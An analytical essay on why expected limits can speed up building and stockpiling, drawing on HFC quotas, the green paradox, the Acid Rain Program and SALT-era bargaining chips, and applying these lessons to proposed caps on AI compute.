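# Arming and stockpiling before a freeze, from SALT to AI compute caps

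## Why an expected limit can speed up building

Anticipatory buildup means building, buying or testing something sooner, or in greater quantity, because a limit on it seems to be coming. It occurs in arms control, trade policy and environmental law. The Nixon administration defended the Safeguard antimissile system partly as something to trade with Moscow, and Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 chips in bulk before Washington restricted their sale in 2025. Announcing a cap on AI chips, or a pause in training the most capable models, might also start a rush that leaves more computing power in the world than the policy's designers intended. No AI cap between states exists, so whether one would cause a rush has to be judged from other cases and theoretical models.

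The limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) illustrates the terms used here. HFCs are gases that refrigerators and air conditioners use, and they trap a great deal of heat in the atmosphere. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed, in the Kigali Amendment, to phase them down. A *cap* is an upper limit on something countable, such as tonnes of gas, missile launchers or AI chips. A *freeze* is a cap at the level each side has already reached, and China accepted one on HFCs from 2024. The *baseline* is the quantity, counted over a stated period, that is used to set the cap; China's was counted from 2020 to 2022. The *notice period* runs from when people learn of a limit, or credibly expect it, to when it takes effect. For China's freeze it was a little over seven years. *Grandfathering* lets holders keep, or count towards their quota, what they had before the rule began.

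China's count began more than three years after the agreement. Anyone who wanted a larger count had time to arrange one.

### Acquiring, holding and using

The incentive to hurry depends a good deal on whether a limit applies to acquiring a thing, having it or using it.

An export control limits what a buyer can acquire. The seller's state forbids or licenses sales abroad without the agreement of the buyer's state, and whatever the buyer already owns keeps working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a related limit, a domestic or international "compute reserve", in which a public body would buy new AI chips and release them to the market at a pace it chose. (Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems.) The report acknowledges that a reserve would not affect access to existing compute, so a company that had filled its data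 centres the year before would keep its lead.

A limit on how much hardware an actor may hold is harder to get around by buying early. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s, a measure of computing speed, under which an actor could own and use five of Nvidia's H100 chips. A sixth H100 would break that cap no matter when the owner bought it, unless the rule exempts chips bought before it took effect.

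Limits on how compute is used do not by themselves limit how much of it a party can own. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets thresholds in operations of training computation, above which it prohibits some runs and has an international authority monitor others. These thresholds do not restrict the number of chips a party may own, but the draft also defines a "covered chip cluster" as anything with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which allows it to regulate holdings too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines what happens if holdings are not limited. Compute keeps growing during a pause that both sides obey, so a side that later cheats in secret needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than it would have needed on the first day.

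### Three reasons to build early

The simplest reason is stockpiling, which means buying more than current use requires because later supply may stop. The European Union introduced quotas for HFCs in 2015. Imports fell from 2010 to 2013, then almost doubled in 2014 to 122,781 tonnes, according to European Environment Agency figures reported by the International Institute of Refrigeration in *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs*. The International Institute for Sustainable Development summarized the agency's report as attributing the rise in gas reaching the market mostly to stockpiling. The refrigeration institute noted that, with so much gas in store, prices had not risen as many in the industry had predicted.

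Builders may also hurry for a different reason, to raise the baseline that will decide their quotas for years afterwards. According to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), some Chinese producers sped up construction of HFC plants to be ready before the 2020–2022 benchmark period and the later competition for quotas. The trade paper listed capacity increases of 80,000 tonnes a year for the gas R32 and 60,000 for R125. It said quotas were valuable because those on the previous generation of refrigerants had caused a shortage that pushed prices up sharply. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies records a Chinese government notice of 28 December 2021 that froze production capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs, two years before Kigali required it, but by then two of the three benchmark years were effectively over. The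 Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains that China's cap leaves room for its emissions to grow. Producers may have inflated the baseline, but a generous formula for setting the cap would have the same effect.

A state may also build to have something to trade. A *bargaining chip* is a weapon or programme that a government funds or keeps at least partly so that it can give it up for a concession. The programme has to worry the other side, and the government has to be able to give it up. It is hard to meet both conditions because a programme impressive enough to worry a rival tends to gain supporters at home, who make it harder to give up.

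Buyers rarely announce their motive, and one buildup can serve two motives, but behaviour gives some evidence. A stockpiler buys right up to the day the limit starts, leaves much of the purchase idle, and buys unusually little afterwards. European HFC purchases fit this pattern. Bulk imports of fluorinated gases fell by 40% in 2015, the first year of quotas. A producer padding its baseline hurries towards the counting date, which may come years before the limit itself, and builds whatever the rule counts. If the rule counts output, its plants will probably run at a loss during the counting period and slow down afterwards. A government building a bargaining chip has strong reason to show it off, since a secret weapon wins no concessions, and its spending should follow the calendar of the talks. If the talks collapse for good and the spending continues, the programme probably had other purposes.

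These signs are weak evidence without some idea of what would have happened anyway. Chinese demand for air conditioning could have justified some of those new plants even if no one had expected a treaty.

### When buying early pays

The simplest decision rule needs three quantities. Buying a unit now, before the buyer needs it, costs an extra *k*: interest, storage, and the chance that a better model comes out next year. With probability *p* the limit arrives. If it does, a unit already in hand is worth *v* more than its ordinary price. If it doesn't, the unit is worth its ordinary price and the buyer has wasted *k*. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome should buy early when

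*p* × *v* > *k*.

If *p* = 0.3, *v* = 50 and *k* = 10, the expected gain is 15 and the cost is 10, so buying early is worthwhile even though the limit will probably never come. At these values of *v* and *k*, any probability above 20% is enough. Rumours of a limit can therefore prompt purchases well before a government has decided anything. The rule also predicts roughly how much a buyer will stockpile. The hundredth spare unit is usually worth less than the first, so *v* falls as the stockpile grows, and the buyer stops when *p* × *v* falls to *k*.

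Rule-makers have most influence over *v*. Suppose the limit carries a cut-off date already in the past, and units acquired after that date cannot be used or counted towards a quota. Then *v* falls to zero, assuming the owner can resell the unit at its ordinary price, and early buying loses 10 every time. (If the owner cannot resell, *v* is below zero.) The effect depends on how believable the cut-off is. Let *q* be the probability that the buyer gives to the authorities enforcing it. The expected gain becomes 15 × (1 − *q*), which drops below 10 once *q* passes one third. On these numbers, even a fairly doubtful cut-off would stop the rush, but one that everybody expects the authorities to waive would do nothing.

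Now suppose there are two rivals, A and B, and whatever one gains by building early, the other loses, as with a lead in missiles. A rival that builds alone spends 10, gains an expected 15, and inflicts an expected loss of 15 on the other. If both build, the gains and losses cancel, and each has a net loss of 10. Each cell below lists A's result first.

| | B waits | B builds early |
|---|---|---|
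| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| **A builds early** | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

A is better off building whatever B does. Building gets A +5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end at −10, when both could have had 0 by holding back. If the eventual limit is a freeze at existing levels, it also locks in the larger arsenals.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. If two refrigerant importers both fill their warehouses, each still has gas to sell when supply is short, although they may bid up the price while stocking up. Arms races and AI races presumably fall somewhere between this case and a purely zero-sum one.

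### The green paradox

Economists have worked on a version of this problem in which the hurry comes from sellers. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, considered the owner of an oil or coal deposit, who can extract a unit today and invest the profit or leave it in the ground and hope for a better price. The owner is indifferent between the two when

*i* = *Ṗ* / (*P* − *g*),

where *i* is the interest rate, *P* the price of the fuel, *Ṗ* the amount by which the price is rising per year, and *g* the cost of extracting a unit. With oil at $65 a barrel, an extraction cost of $10 and interest at 5%, a barrel in the ground has to gain $2.75 over the year to be worth leaving there. Suppose the owner comes to expect climate policies that will push future prices down. The barrel will no longer gain $2.75, so the owner pumps now, and emissions rise ahead of the policy that was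 supposed to cut them. Sinn called this the green paradox.

Not every climate policy backfires. Policies that cut demand lower today's price, which discourages extraction now, but they also lower the price the owner expects later, which encourages it. A tax that takes the same share of profits every year does not change the pace of extraction, because the owner cannot avoid it by selling earlier or later. For a tax on sales, Sinn's condition is that extraction speeds up if the tax rate grows faster than the owner's discount rate multiplied by extraction cost as a share of the price. He put the average cost of producing crude oil in 2006 at about 15% of its spot price. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold is therefore growth of 0.75% a year, so a tax rising from 20% to 20.15% would be neutral and a steeper rise would speed up extraction. The most expensive barrels to extract cost far more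 than the average, so the threshold for them is probably higher.

The model also assumes that owners will eventually extract everything, so policy can only change when they do it. If a substitute were cheap enough that some coal stayed in the ground forever, the case for the paradox would weaken.

Sinn's owner and a stockpiler both act early because they fear that conditions will be worse later. The owner fears a fall in demand and sells, which pushes the price down during the notice period, while the stockpiler fears a fall in supply and buys, which pushes it up. Whether the price falls or rises therefore helps to tell the two cases apart.

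### Preparing for a negotiation

Sinn's owners take the coming policy as given, but states that will negotiate the limit themselves can try to influence its terms. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2010, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2011), Beccherle and Tirole modelled what such states do in the meantime. Their model has two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region sets its own environmental policy, strict or lax. A lax policy leaves it with dirty equipment and makes later cuts more expensive. In the second period, the regions bargain over emissions and side payments, and they split the gain from an agreement according to their bargaining power.

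Knowing that talks are coming gives each region two extra reasons to be lax. The first is what the paper calls brinkmanship. A region full of coal plants would pollute heavily if the talks failed, so its neighbour will concede more to avoid failure. This works best for a region with strong bargaining power whose neighbour suffers badly from pollution. The second reason, intertemporal substitution, matters most to regions with little bargaining power. What such a region gets from the deal depends mainly on how it would fare without one, and without one it would pollute freely and have little use for clean equipment. It therefore invests as though no agreement were coming. If α is a region's share of the bargaining gains, brinkmanship has weight α in its calculation and substitution has weight 1 − α. Both encourage laxity, so shifting bargaining power from one region to the other doesn't remove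 the problem. When damage rises more than proportionally with total pollution, a region committed to high emissions also makes each additional tonne more harmful, which induces the other to cut back.

Compared with an agreement in the first period, delay always raises pollution both before and after the eventual agreement. Delayed talks can be better or worse than never negotiating. In the paper's example of investment in green equipment, regions invest exactly as little as they would if no talks were expected, and the eventual agreement still does some good. In another example, regions can issue pollution permits early for use in the second period. If demand for permits is linear and regions value domestic pollution at their firms' profits, they issue so many that emissions are the same as they would have been without negotiation. Beccherle and Tirole mention other cases in which delayed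 talks are worse than none. They advise countries that can't reach an ambitious treaty today to at least agree now to limit the permits they bank or sell ahead.

Harstad (2012), in *Climate Contracts*, found a related result in a model where countries negotiate repeatedly. If a contract can set emission levels but not investments, countries invest too little in technology when the contract is short or close to expiry. This is because a country that has lowered its cost of cutting emissions can expect the others to ask it for larger cuts in the next negotiation.

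These are models, and their authors chose the assumptions. They add to the rule with *p*, *v* and *k* the idea that *v* can come from the bargaining itself. In Beccherle and Tirole's model, a dirty power plant is valuable in the talks because its owner would find it expensive to give up. A weapon that serves as a bargaining chip has to be something its owner can give up, so the analogy is only partial.

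### A test with American coal

The United States unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on the green paradox. President George H. W. Bush proposed a cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants in the summer of 1989 and signed it into law on 15 November 1990, as the Acid Rain Program. It took effect on 1 January 1995 for 263 of the older, dirtier generating units ("Phase I"). If Sinn's argument holds, mine owners, especially those with high-sulphur coal, should have sold more coal during those four years. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the predictions that the price of coal would fall, that plants would buy more of it, and that the coal they bought would contain more sulphur.

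The law based each unit's allowances on its fuel use in 1985–87, so a plant could not get a bigger quota by burning more coal in 1992. This makes the test cleaner because it removes the baseline motive.

The data are monthly federal records of coal deliveries to power plants from 1986 to 1994. The study used spot market purchases to measure prices, because long-term contracts, which covered most coal, respond slowly to news. It measured the effect on quantities by comparing Phase I plants with other plants, before and after the law. Federal rules already bound those other plants, so they had little room to react to cheap coal. A first comparison with plants nationwide failed because the two groups had followed different trends before 1990, so the study narrowed the comparison to plants in the same states, 288 in all, whose earlier trends matched.

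As predicted, spot coal was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for high-sulphur coal widened by roughly 40%. The price estimate is the weaker half of the design because it has no comparison group. It adjusts for factors such as transport costs and mine productivity, but anything else that made coal cheaper around 1990 could account for part of the 9%.

Phase I plants as a group took no more coal than the comparison plants. But those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market took in roughly 14 to 17% more coal, measured by energy content, than other Phase I plants. The expected limit may not explain this difference, since a plant that needed extra coal for any reason could buy it on the spot market and so land in this group. Di Maria and colleagues partly addressed this concern by sorting plants by their spot share over the whole period, which gave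 similar results.

The prediction failed completely for sulphur. Phase I plants were buying cleaner coal on the spot market as early as 1991 to prepare for the cap, and the shift was strongest where state regulators wanted to approve compliance plans in advance.

Di Maria and colleagues concluded that the paradox had not materialised, but they gave reasons for caution. Most of the plants already ran near full capacity, long contracts tied them to their suppliers, and four years was too short to justify enlarging an old power station. The few buyers who could respond did, so the finding is best read as a result about buyers who could not easily do so.

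### When an expected limit slows buying

The Acid Rain Program was a limit on use. A plant could stockpile as much coal as it liked, but from 1995 it needed an allowance for every tonne of sulphur dioxide it emitted, so it had little reason to stockpile high-sulphur coal. An expected limit on use can make the restricted good worth less. Coal companies' share prices fell when Bush announced his proposal in June 1989, according to work by Kahn and Knittel that Di Maria and colleagues cite.

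In the decision rule, *v* is negative when the limit would make a unit worth less than its ordinary price. If the unit would be worth 40 less and *p* = 0.3, an early buyer expects to lose 12 on top of the 10 that buying early costs. It is better off waiting, and a buyer with doubts may cancel an order it would otherwise have placed.

For AI chips, the sign of *v* is not obvious. An expected cap on training runs makes a giant cluster less attractive to a company that wanted it for training. But the same chips can serve customers, which supports their value, and an owner who thinks the cap is temporary may want them ready for when it lifts. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A chip bought just before such a pause would be five years old at the restart, and the buyer would have to guess what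 it would be worth by then.

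## Weapons funded as bargaining chips for SALT

American officials defended one nuclear programme after another as a bargaining chip during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In these talks, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them. The first round opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and ended in May 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The second round, SALT II, lasted for most of the 1970s.

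The United States traded away most of one programme, the Safeguard missile defence. It kept multiple warheads, the Trident missile and the long-range cruise missile, and it cancelled the B-1 bomber without getting anything in return.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

Washington's first attempt at a deal failed. In January 1967 President Johnson proposed talks on limiting both missiles and missile defences. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow and was well behind the United States in missiles. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, that summer, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject whenever strategic arms came up. Johnson then approved Sentinel, a thin missile defence for American cities.

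President Nixon announced Safeguard as the replacement for Sentinel on 14 March 1969. The full plan called for twelve sites, nineteen radars and several hundred interceptor missiles, and the first two sites were to protect missile bases. According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the administration publicly justified the system by pointing to the Soviet build-up of heavy missiles such as the SS-9. It also spoke of defending cities against China and accidental launches. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, describes defense as the ostensible purpose and leverage in the coming talks as the primary one. Nitze, who lobbied Congress for Safeguard, thought both reasons were good.

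The Senate nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969, when senators split evenly on an amendment that would have forbidden it while allowing research on other missile defences, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. A few years later officials put the general argument about leverage to Congress bluntly. *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's annual report for the 1975 budget year, which described specific weapon programmes as "the coin of this particular realm".

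The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. The United States therefore gave up ten of Safeguard's twelve planned sites. In return, the Soviet Union accepted the same limit on its own defences and, through the Interim Agreement, stopped adding missile launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced each country's two sites to one. Nitze had wanted to exchange limits on Safeguard for cuts in Soviet heavy missiles, but by 1975 the Soviet Union had deployed a more capable heavy missile, the SS-18.

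The United States finished a single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, for about $6 billion. It reached full operation in October 1975, and Congress voted that autumn to close it.

### What Safeguard bought

Cooper (2025) argues in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* that funding weapons as bargaining chips worked. In 1967, Moscow would not discuss limits on missile defence. Washington then went ahead with its own system, and less than five years later the two governments signed a treaty.

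Hayes thought that each side had given up something it did not much want. Congress was unlikely to vote enough money for a large ABM deployment. By 1974 it appeared that the Soviet Union had been more interested in testing a new generation of missiles than in adding to the old one. When the two governments later cut the limit to one ABM site each, neither had plans for a second.

How much this weakens Cooper's case depends on what Moscow believed at the time. Nitze was sure that Soviet leaders followed American politics closely, and he feared that Congress would cut Safeguard's funding as soon as a first agreement was signed. But nobody in 1970 could be certain how the next vote would go, since the programme had survived the last one. If Soviet planners saw a one-in-three chance that Congress would pay for all twelve sites, a treaty ruling them out was worth about a third as much to them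 as it would have been if the full system were certain. They would still have had a reason to sign, though a much weaker one.

The Soviet change of mind has another explanation. Kieninger writes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up in missiles, and by 1969 they nearly had. They also wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. This second motive partly supports Cooper, because without an American programme there would have been no race to avoid. Safeguard probably helped, but Soviet parity and the American programme arrived within a few years of each other, and the record is not enough to separate their effects cleanly.

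Weak support in Congress made Safeguard less useful as a threat but easier to give up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted something in return for approving the treaty, and Nixon reportedly agreed to speed up the Trident submarine programme, according to the former arms-control official Scoville (1977) in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*. Scoville also says that the money saved on missile defence often went to offensive weapons. A full account of Safeguard's cost as a bargaining chip would have to include some of that spending.

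### Multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The Johnson administration authorised the programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which more warheads could overwhelm. The first test took place on 16 August 1968.

A MIRV ban had to come early to be enforceable. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests, but once a country had deployed the warheads, outsiders could count them only by inspecting the missiles, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile and scheduled another 21 for the following year. Each test made a ban less attractive to Moscow, because the United States would keep a technology it had already proved.

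Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, proposed in 1969 that the United States and the Soviet Union "stop where we are" on MIRVs, missile defences and launchers. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on each SS-9, so that 400 of those missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads. Nixon forbade him to make the offer. In October 1969, Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, by telephone that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted to hold the line.

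Congress was pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so the White House designed one that Moscow would refuse. The American proposal of April 1970 prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it demanded on-site inspection. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections. Each side had exempted the activity it most needed, since the Americans had done much of their testing and could go on manufacturing, while the Soviets still needed to test. The first American MIRVs entered service in 1970.

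Scoville counts MIRVs as a bargaining chip. He writes that the ABM Treaty removed the main military reason for them, and that the Defense Department then argued they would persuade the Soviet Union to accept a ban. The documents Kieninger cites suggest that the White House never intended to trade them away. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident that America's lead in warheads would last as long as the Interim Agreement did, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

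The American lead shrank faster than Nixon and Kissinger had expected. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs around the end of 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each side. Scoville believed the Soviet Union had none at the time, and he counted only about 1,000 on the American side even in early 1977. The ceiling therefore left both sides room to keep building, and Scoville thought it authorised the Soviet programme.

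The Soviets might not have agreed to a MIRV ban in 1969 on any terms. Their delegation never raised MIRVs during the first talks in Helsinki, and their larger missiles would eventually be able to carry more of them than American ones. But Smith thought the Soviets might have been waiting for the Americans to bring the subject up, which Nixon had not allowed him to do.

### Trident, the B-1 and the cruise missile

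Defense Secretary Melvin Laird responded to the 1972 agreements by recommending that the United States accelerate Trident, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, and begin work on a long-range nuclear cruise missile. According to *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980), Laird had become convinced that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority, and he wanted to show that the United States would match its pace.

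The bargaining over Trident seems to have been mainly with the American military, given Nixon's reported promise to the Joint Chiefs. The missile was never traded for a Soviet weapon. It had a range of 4,000 nautical miles, and the navy began deploying it in 1979.

In his report for the 1975 budget, Schlesinger applied the argument more widely. He presented several research and development programmes as "hedges against the unknown outcome of SALT II" and told Congress that Soviet actions would determine the level of American forces. Programmes defended this way are hard to criticise while talks continue, because the country needs the weapons if the talks go badly and its negotiators need something to offer if they go well.

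The B-1 bomber won no concessions. President Carter cancelled it in 1977, and his administration proposed a large force of air-launched cruise missiles for the older B-52s. President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, written during Reagan's presidency, a participant in arms negotiations claimed that supporters had called virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity. The claim about deployment is accurate for MIRVs and Trident, but not for Safeguard, which had only one site, or for the B-1, which Carter cancelled.

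The cruise missile is the clearest example of a bargaining chip that its owner came to value as a weapon. The submarine-launched version was in effect a small pilotless jet, about 20 feet long, that flew below 200 feet and looked about as large as a seagull on radar. The Pentagon proposed it in June 1972, within a month of the signing in Moscow. Huisken finds clear evidence of a bargaining motive. Early in SALT, the Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would have little reason to reconsider unless the United States had something comparable. Kissinger later said that he had supported the programme as a chip for SALT II, and expressed surprise that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it.

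The missile was briefly valuable as a bargaining chip. By early 1975 Moscow was deeply worried about it and Washington had not yet decided what to use it for, so American negotiators could, in principle, have given up a great deal without taking anything important from the armed forces. But American planners came to see the missile as a cheap way to strengthen Western Europe's defence, several NATO allies took an interest, and pressure grew on the negotiators not to bargain it away.

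Huisken points out that the Soviet offer would have depended on how dangerous the Soviet Union judged the missile to be and how strong it judged the missile's support in the United States to be. Strong support could therefore lead the Soviet Union to offer more, even as it made the missile harder for the United States to trade away. American officials described the threat in terms of what the Soviet Union would have to spend on air defence, which they estimated could reach $6–7 billion a year. Huisken thought such estimates were probably too high, because the Soviet Union was already preparing to defend against low-flying bombers.

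By the end of the decade, the draft SALT II treaty included a protocol that barred deploying sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres for only two years. Verification had become difficult because nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead by looking at it. In February 1979, American officials disclosed that the Soviet Union was testing its own long-range air-launched cruise missile. The Monitor reported that the United States was by then planning to buy more than 8,500 cruise missiles.

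### Why credible chips are hard to trade

Hayes had offered an explanation for this pattern in 1974, when the cruise missile programme was two years old. The United States said it wanted to reduce arms, both in SALT and in parallel talks on conventional forces in Europe. It also insisted on equality with the Soviet Union, and it tried to get there with bargaining chips. Hayes did not object to equality as such, because two states can be equal at a low level, nor did he think that chips always fail. He argued that the two policies together would defeat American aims, in these steps:

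1. A competent opponent won't give something for nothing, so a chip has to look like a weapon that its owner intends to keep. The owner must develop it, test it and argue in public that the country needs it.
2. This effort creates supporters. Money has gone in, officers and officials have built careers on the programme, and some of the public now believes that the weapon is essential.
3. If the two sides begin roughly equal, a state that trades a real weapon for a mere chip ends up behind. A state that insists on equality will therefore prepare chips of its own.
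4. The negotiators spend their time cancelling chips against chips, and existing forces remain as they were.
5. If the talks fail, or the agreement leaves out even some of the chips, the arsenals grow.

The same process can protect old weapons. Officials who hope to trade away obsolete bombers or surplus troops must defend them as indispensable until a deal is reached, and in Hayes's view this keeps force levels from falling.

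Hayes overstates his case when he says that equality and chips together are "sufficient" to prevent reductions. His third step assumes that each side can offer something it values equally little. Two governments might value the same weapons differently, and then each could give up what it values less. Even so, his second step describes the cruise missile very well.

Thomas Schelling's 1975 essay *A Framework for the Evaluation of Arms-Control Proposals* offers a way to examine which weapons a state would really prefer to trade. For any one weapon, there are four possible outcomes: both states have it, neither has it, only the first has it, or only the second has it. How each state ranks these outcomes determines what sort of agreement is possible.

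Suppose a weapon is worth *b* to its owner, net of its cost, and does harm *h* to the rival, and that these values are the same for both countries. Each country ends with *b* − *h* if both arm and 0 if neither does.

| *b* | *h* | Both arm | Neither arms | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −6 each | 0 each | Build if there is no treaty, but prefer a mutual ban |
| 4 | 3 | +1 each | 0 each | Keep the weapon and refuse a ban |
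| −2 | 10 | −12 each | 0 each | Cancel it with or without a treaty |

The first row describes the same trap that rivals A and B faced over building early, so a trade is worth making. The second row resembles the White House's view of MIRVs in 1969. Nixon and Kissinger expected to keep their technical lead, so they saw the harm from Soviet MIRVs as small and distant. Smith's agency thought the harm would be much greater, which would move MIRVs to the first row and make a ban attractive.

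The third row describes a pure bargaining chip, a weapon that its owner would be better off without. Safeguard's opponents in the Senate saw it this way. The owner can still pretend to want the weapon and ask for concessions in return for giving it up, but it must fund the programme every year to keep up the pretence, and a rival that recognises the bluff can wait for the programme to end. Spending money to make the bluff credible may also change how much the owner wants the weapon. The cruise missile probably began near the third row and had moved away from it by the late 1970s, as the armed forces and the allies found uses for it.

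Specialists were reaching similar conclusions at about this time. Bresler and Gray examined the practice in *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977). Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American delegation who cites their article, viewed the talks as a whole more favourably. In *Salt I* (1978), he judged the agreements a substantial achievement, above all the ABM Treaty, but warned that pursuing bargaining chips can hinder arms control and add to the competition.

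Scoville wanted to stop a programme first and then negotiate a treaty to make the halt permanent. He cited Nixon's decision in 1969 to end American work on biological weapons, which was followed by an international ban in 1972. A unilateral halt is quick, and a government can undo it more easily than it can leave a treaty. Hayes similarly proposed that the United States withdraw some forces from Europe, or retire the B-52s without building the B-1, and then publicly challenge Moscow to do the same. The biological weapons case is weak evidence for this approach, however, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built an enormous programme. This kind of restraint works only if a state can see what its rival is doing or can tolerate being cheated.

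### NATO's missiles in Europe

The best case for bargaining chips came a few years after these criticisms. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe with three nuclear warheads, and NATO had no similar land-based missile. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers announced the dual-track decision. The United States would station almost 600 missiles in Western Europe from 1983, close enough to hit targets in the Soviet Union, and until then would seek a treaty that set equal limits. Some were to be ground-launched cruise missiles, descended from the weapon that Laird had started in 1972.

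Moscow at first refused to talk but agreed in less than a year, and formal negotiations began in late 1981. Soviet negotiators rejected intrusive inspections while their government tried to turn Western European opinion against the deployment. Despite large protests, the first missiles arrived in November 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of these talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and the parallel START talks on long-range weapons.

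In January 1985, as the deployments neared completion, the two governments agreed to resume negotiations. The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further than NATO's original offer. It eliminated both countries' land-based missiles of short and intermediate range worldwide, including those with conventional warheads.

American officials who took part told Cooper that the deployments made the difference. One of them, M. Elaine Bunn, called the missiles "absolutely essential" and said the Soviet Union returned once it knew NATO was serious. Their recollections deserve weight because they saw Soviet behaviour change during the negotiations. But they were recalling their own side's success decades later, and a negotiator can see that the other delegation has become more serious without knowing why.

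The main rival explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to reform the economy and improve relations with the West. Cooper attributes this objection to Amy Woolf, a former congressional analyst, and Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian arms control. Woolf also lists budgets, technology and domestic politics among the Soviet motives, and argues that American spending may not have been necessary in some cases. Cooper replies that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took office, and that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring him to power.

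Cooper is right about the dates, but agreeing to talk in January 1985 was a much smaller step than agreeing to destroy an entire class of missiles in 1987. The deployments may well explain the agreement to talk, and Gorbachev may well explain much of the 1987 agreement. But without the deployed missiles, even a willing Soviet leader would have had little reason to give up the SS-20s for nothing.

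NATO's plan also differed from the American bargaining chips of the 1970s by naming the weapons, the date and the kind of treaty that would remove the need for them. Protests in Western Europe made it doubtful that the alliance would deploy the missiles, but once it did, their unpopularity left governments with no strong reason to keep them. It is rare for governments to make a credible threat with weapons they are reluctant to keep. Carter and Reagan's cruise missiles at sea and on bombers faced no comparable opposition, and the treaty did not limit them.

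Even here, the threat failed to produce a treaty during the notice period, so NATO had to build and deploy the weapons before it could trade them away. The four years' notice also didn't stop the Soviet force from growing. Huisken reported about 140 SS-20 launchers in service at the end of 1979 and output of three to five a month. At that rate, four more years would have added roughly 140 to 240. These figures don't show whether the prospect of a limit sped up production.

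The INF Treaty only partly refutes Hayes. NATO used missiles as bargaining chips to seek equality, but it began behind in intermediate-range missiles, and Hayes's argument starts from rough equality. START is harder to reconcile with his argument. Reagan argued in May 1983 that the large MX missile was a key to arms reduction, and his administration told Congress that new strategic weapons would provide leverage. The eventual treaty made deep cuts in both sides' long-range forces, to equal levels. The United States curtailed production of the MX and cancelled both its rail-mobile version and a smaller mobile missile called Midgetman. Cooper argues that Moscow was ahead in heavy and mobile missiles when this bargaining began, but the overall balance was much closer than it had been for intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

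### The case for trying it again

Cooper wants Washington to return to this approach with Russia and China. In his view, the United States spent more than a decade asking for talks and modernising its nuclear forces without enlarging them, while both rivals expanded theirs and saw no reason to stop. He recommends a limited buildup to persuade Russia and China that they can't win a nuclear arms race, and a proposal for equal limits on all three countries.

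His first step was to add 25 to 50 warheads to existing American missiles when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. He also suggests studying a new heavy missile and continuing work on a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. At the same time, the United States would offer an immediate freeze on the most destabilising new delivery systems, such as weapons that partly orbit the Earth before descending on their targets.

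One of Cooper's better arguments is that both governments supported a freeze when it would preserve their own lead. In 1967 the United States was ahead in missiles and proposed a freeze, which the Soviet Union rejected because it was catching up. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead, by Cooper's reckoning, and favoured a freeze, while Reagan opposed one because he was trying to close the gap. A country with a growing arsenal will therefore probably refuse a freeze unless it expects its relative position to get worse.

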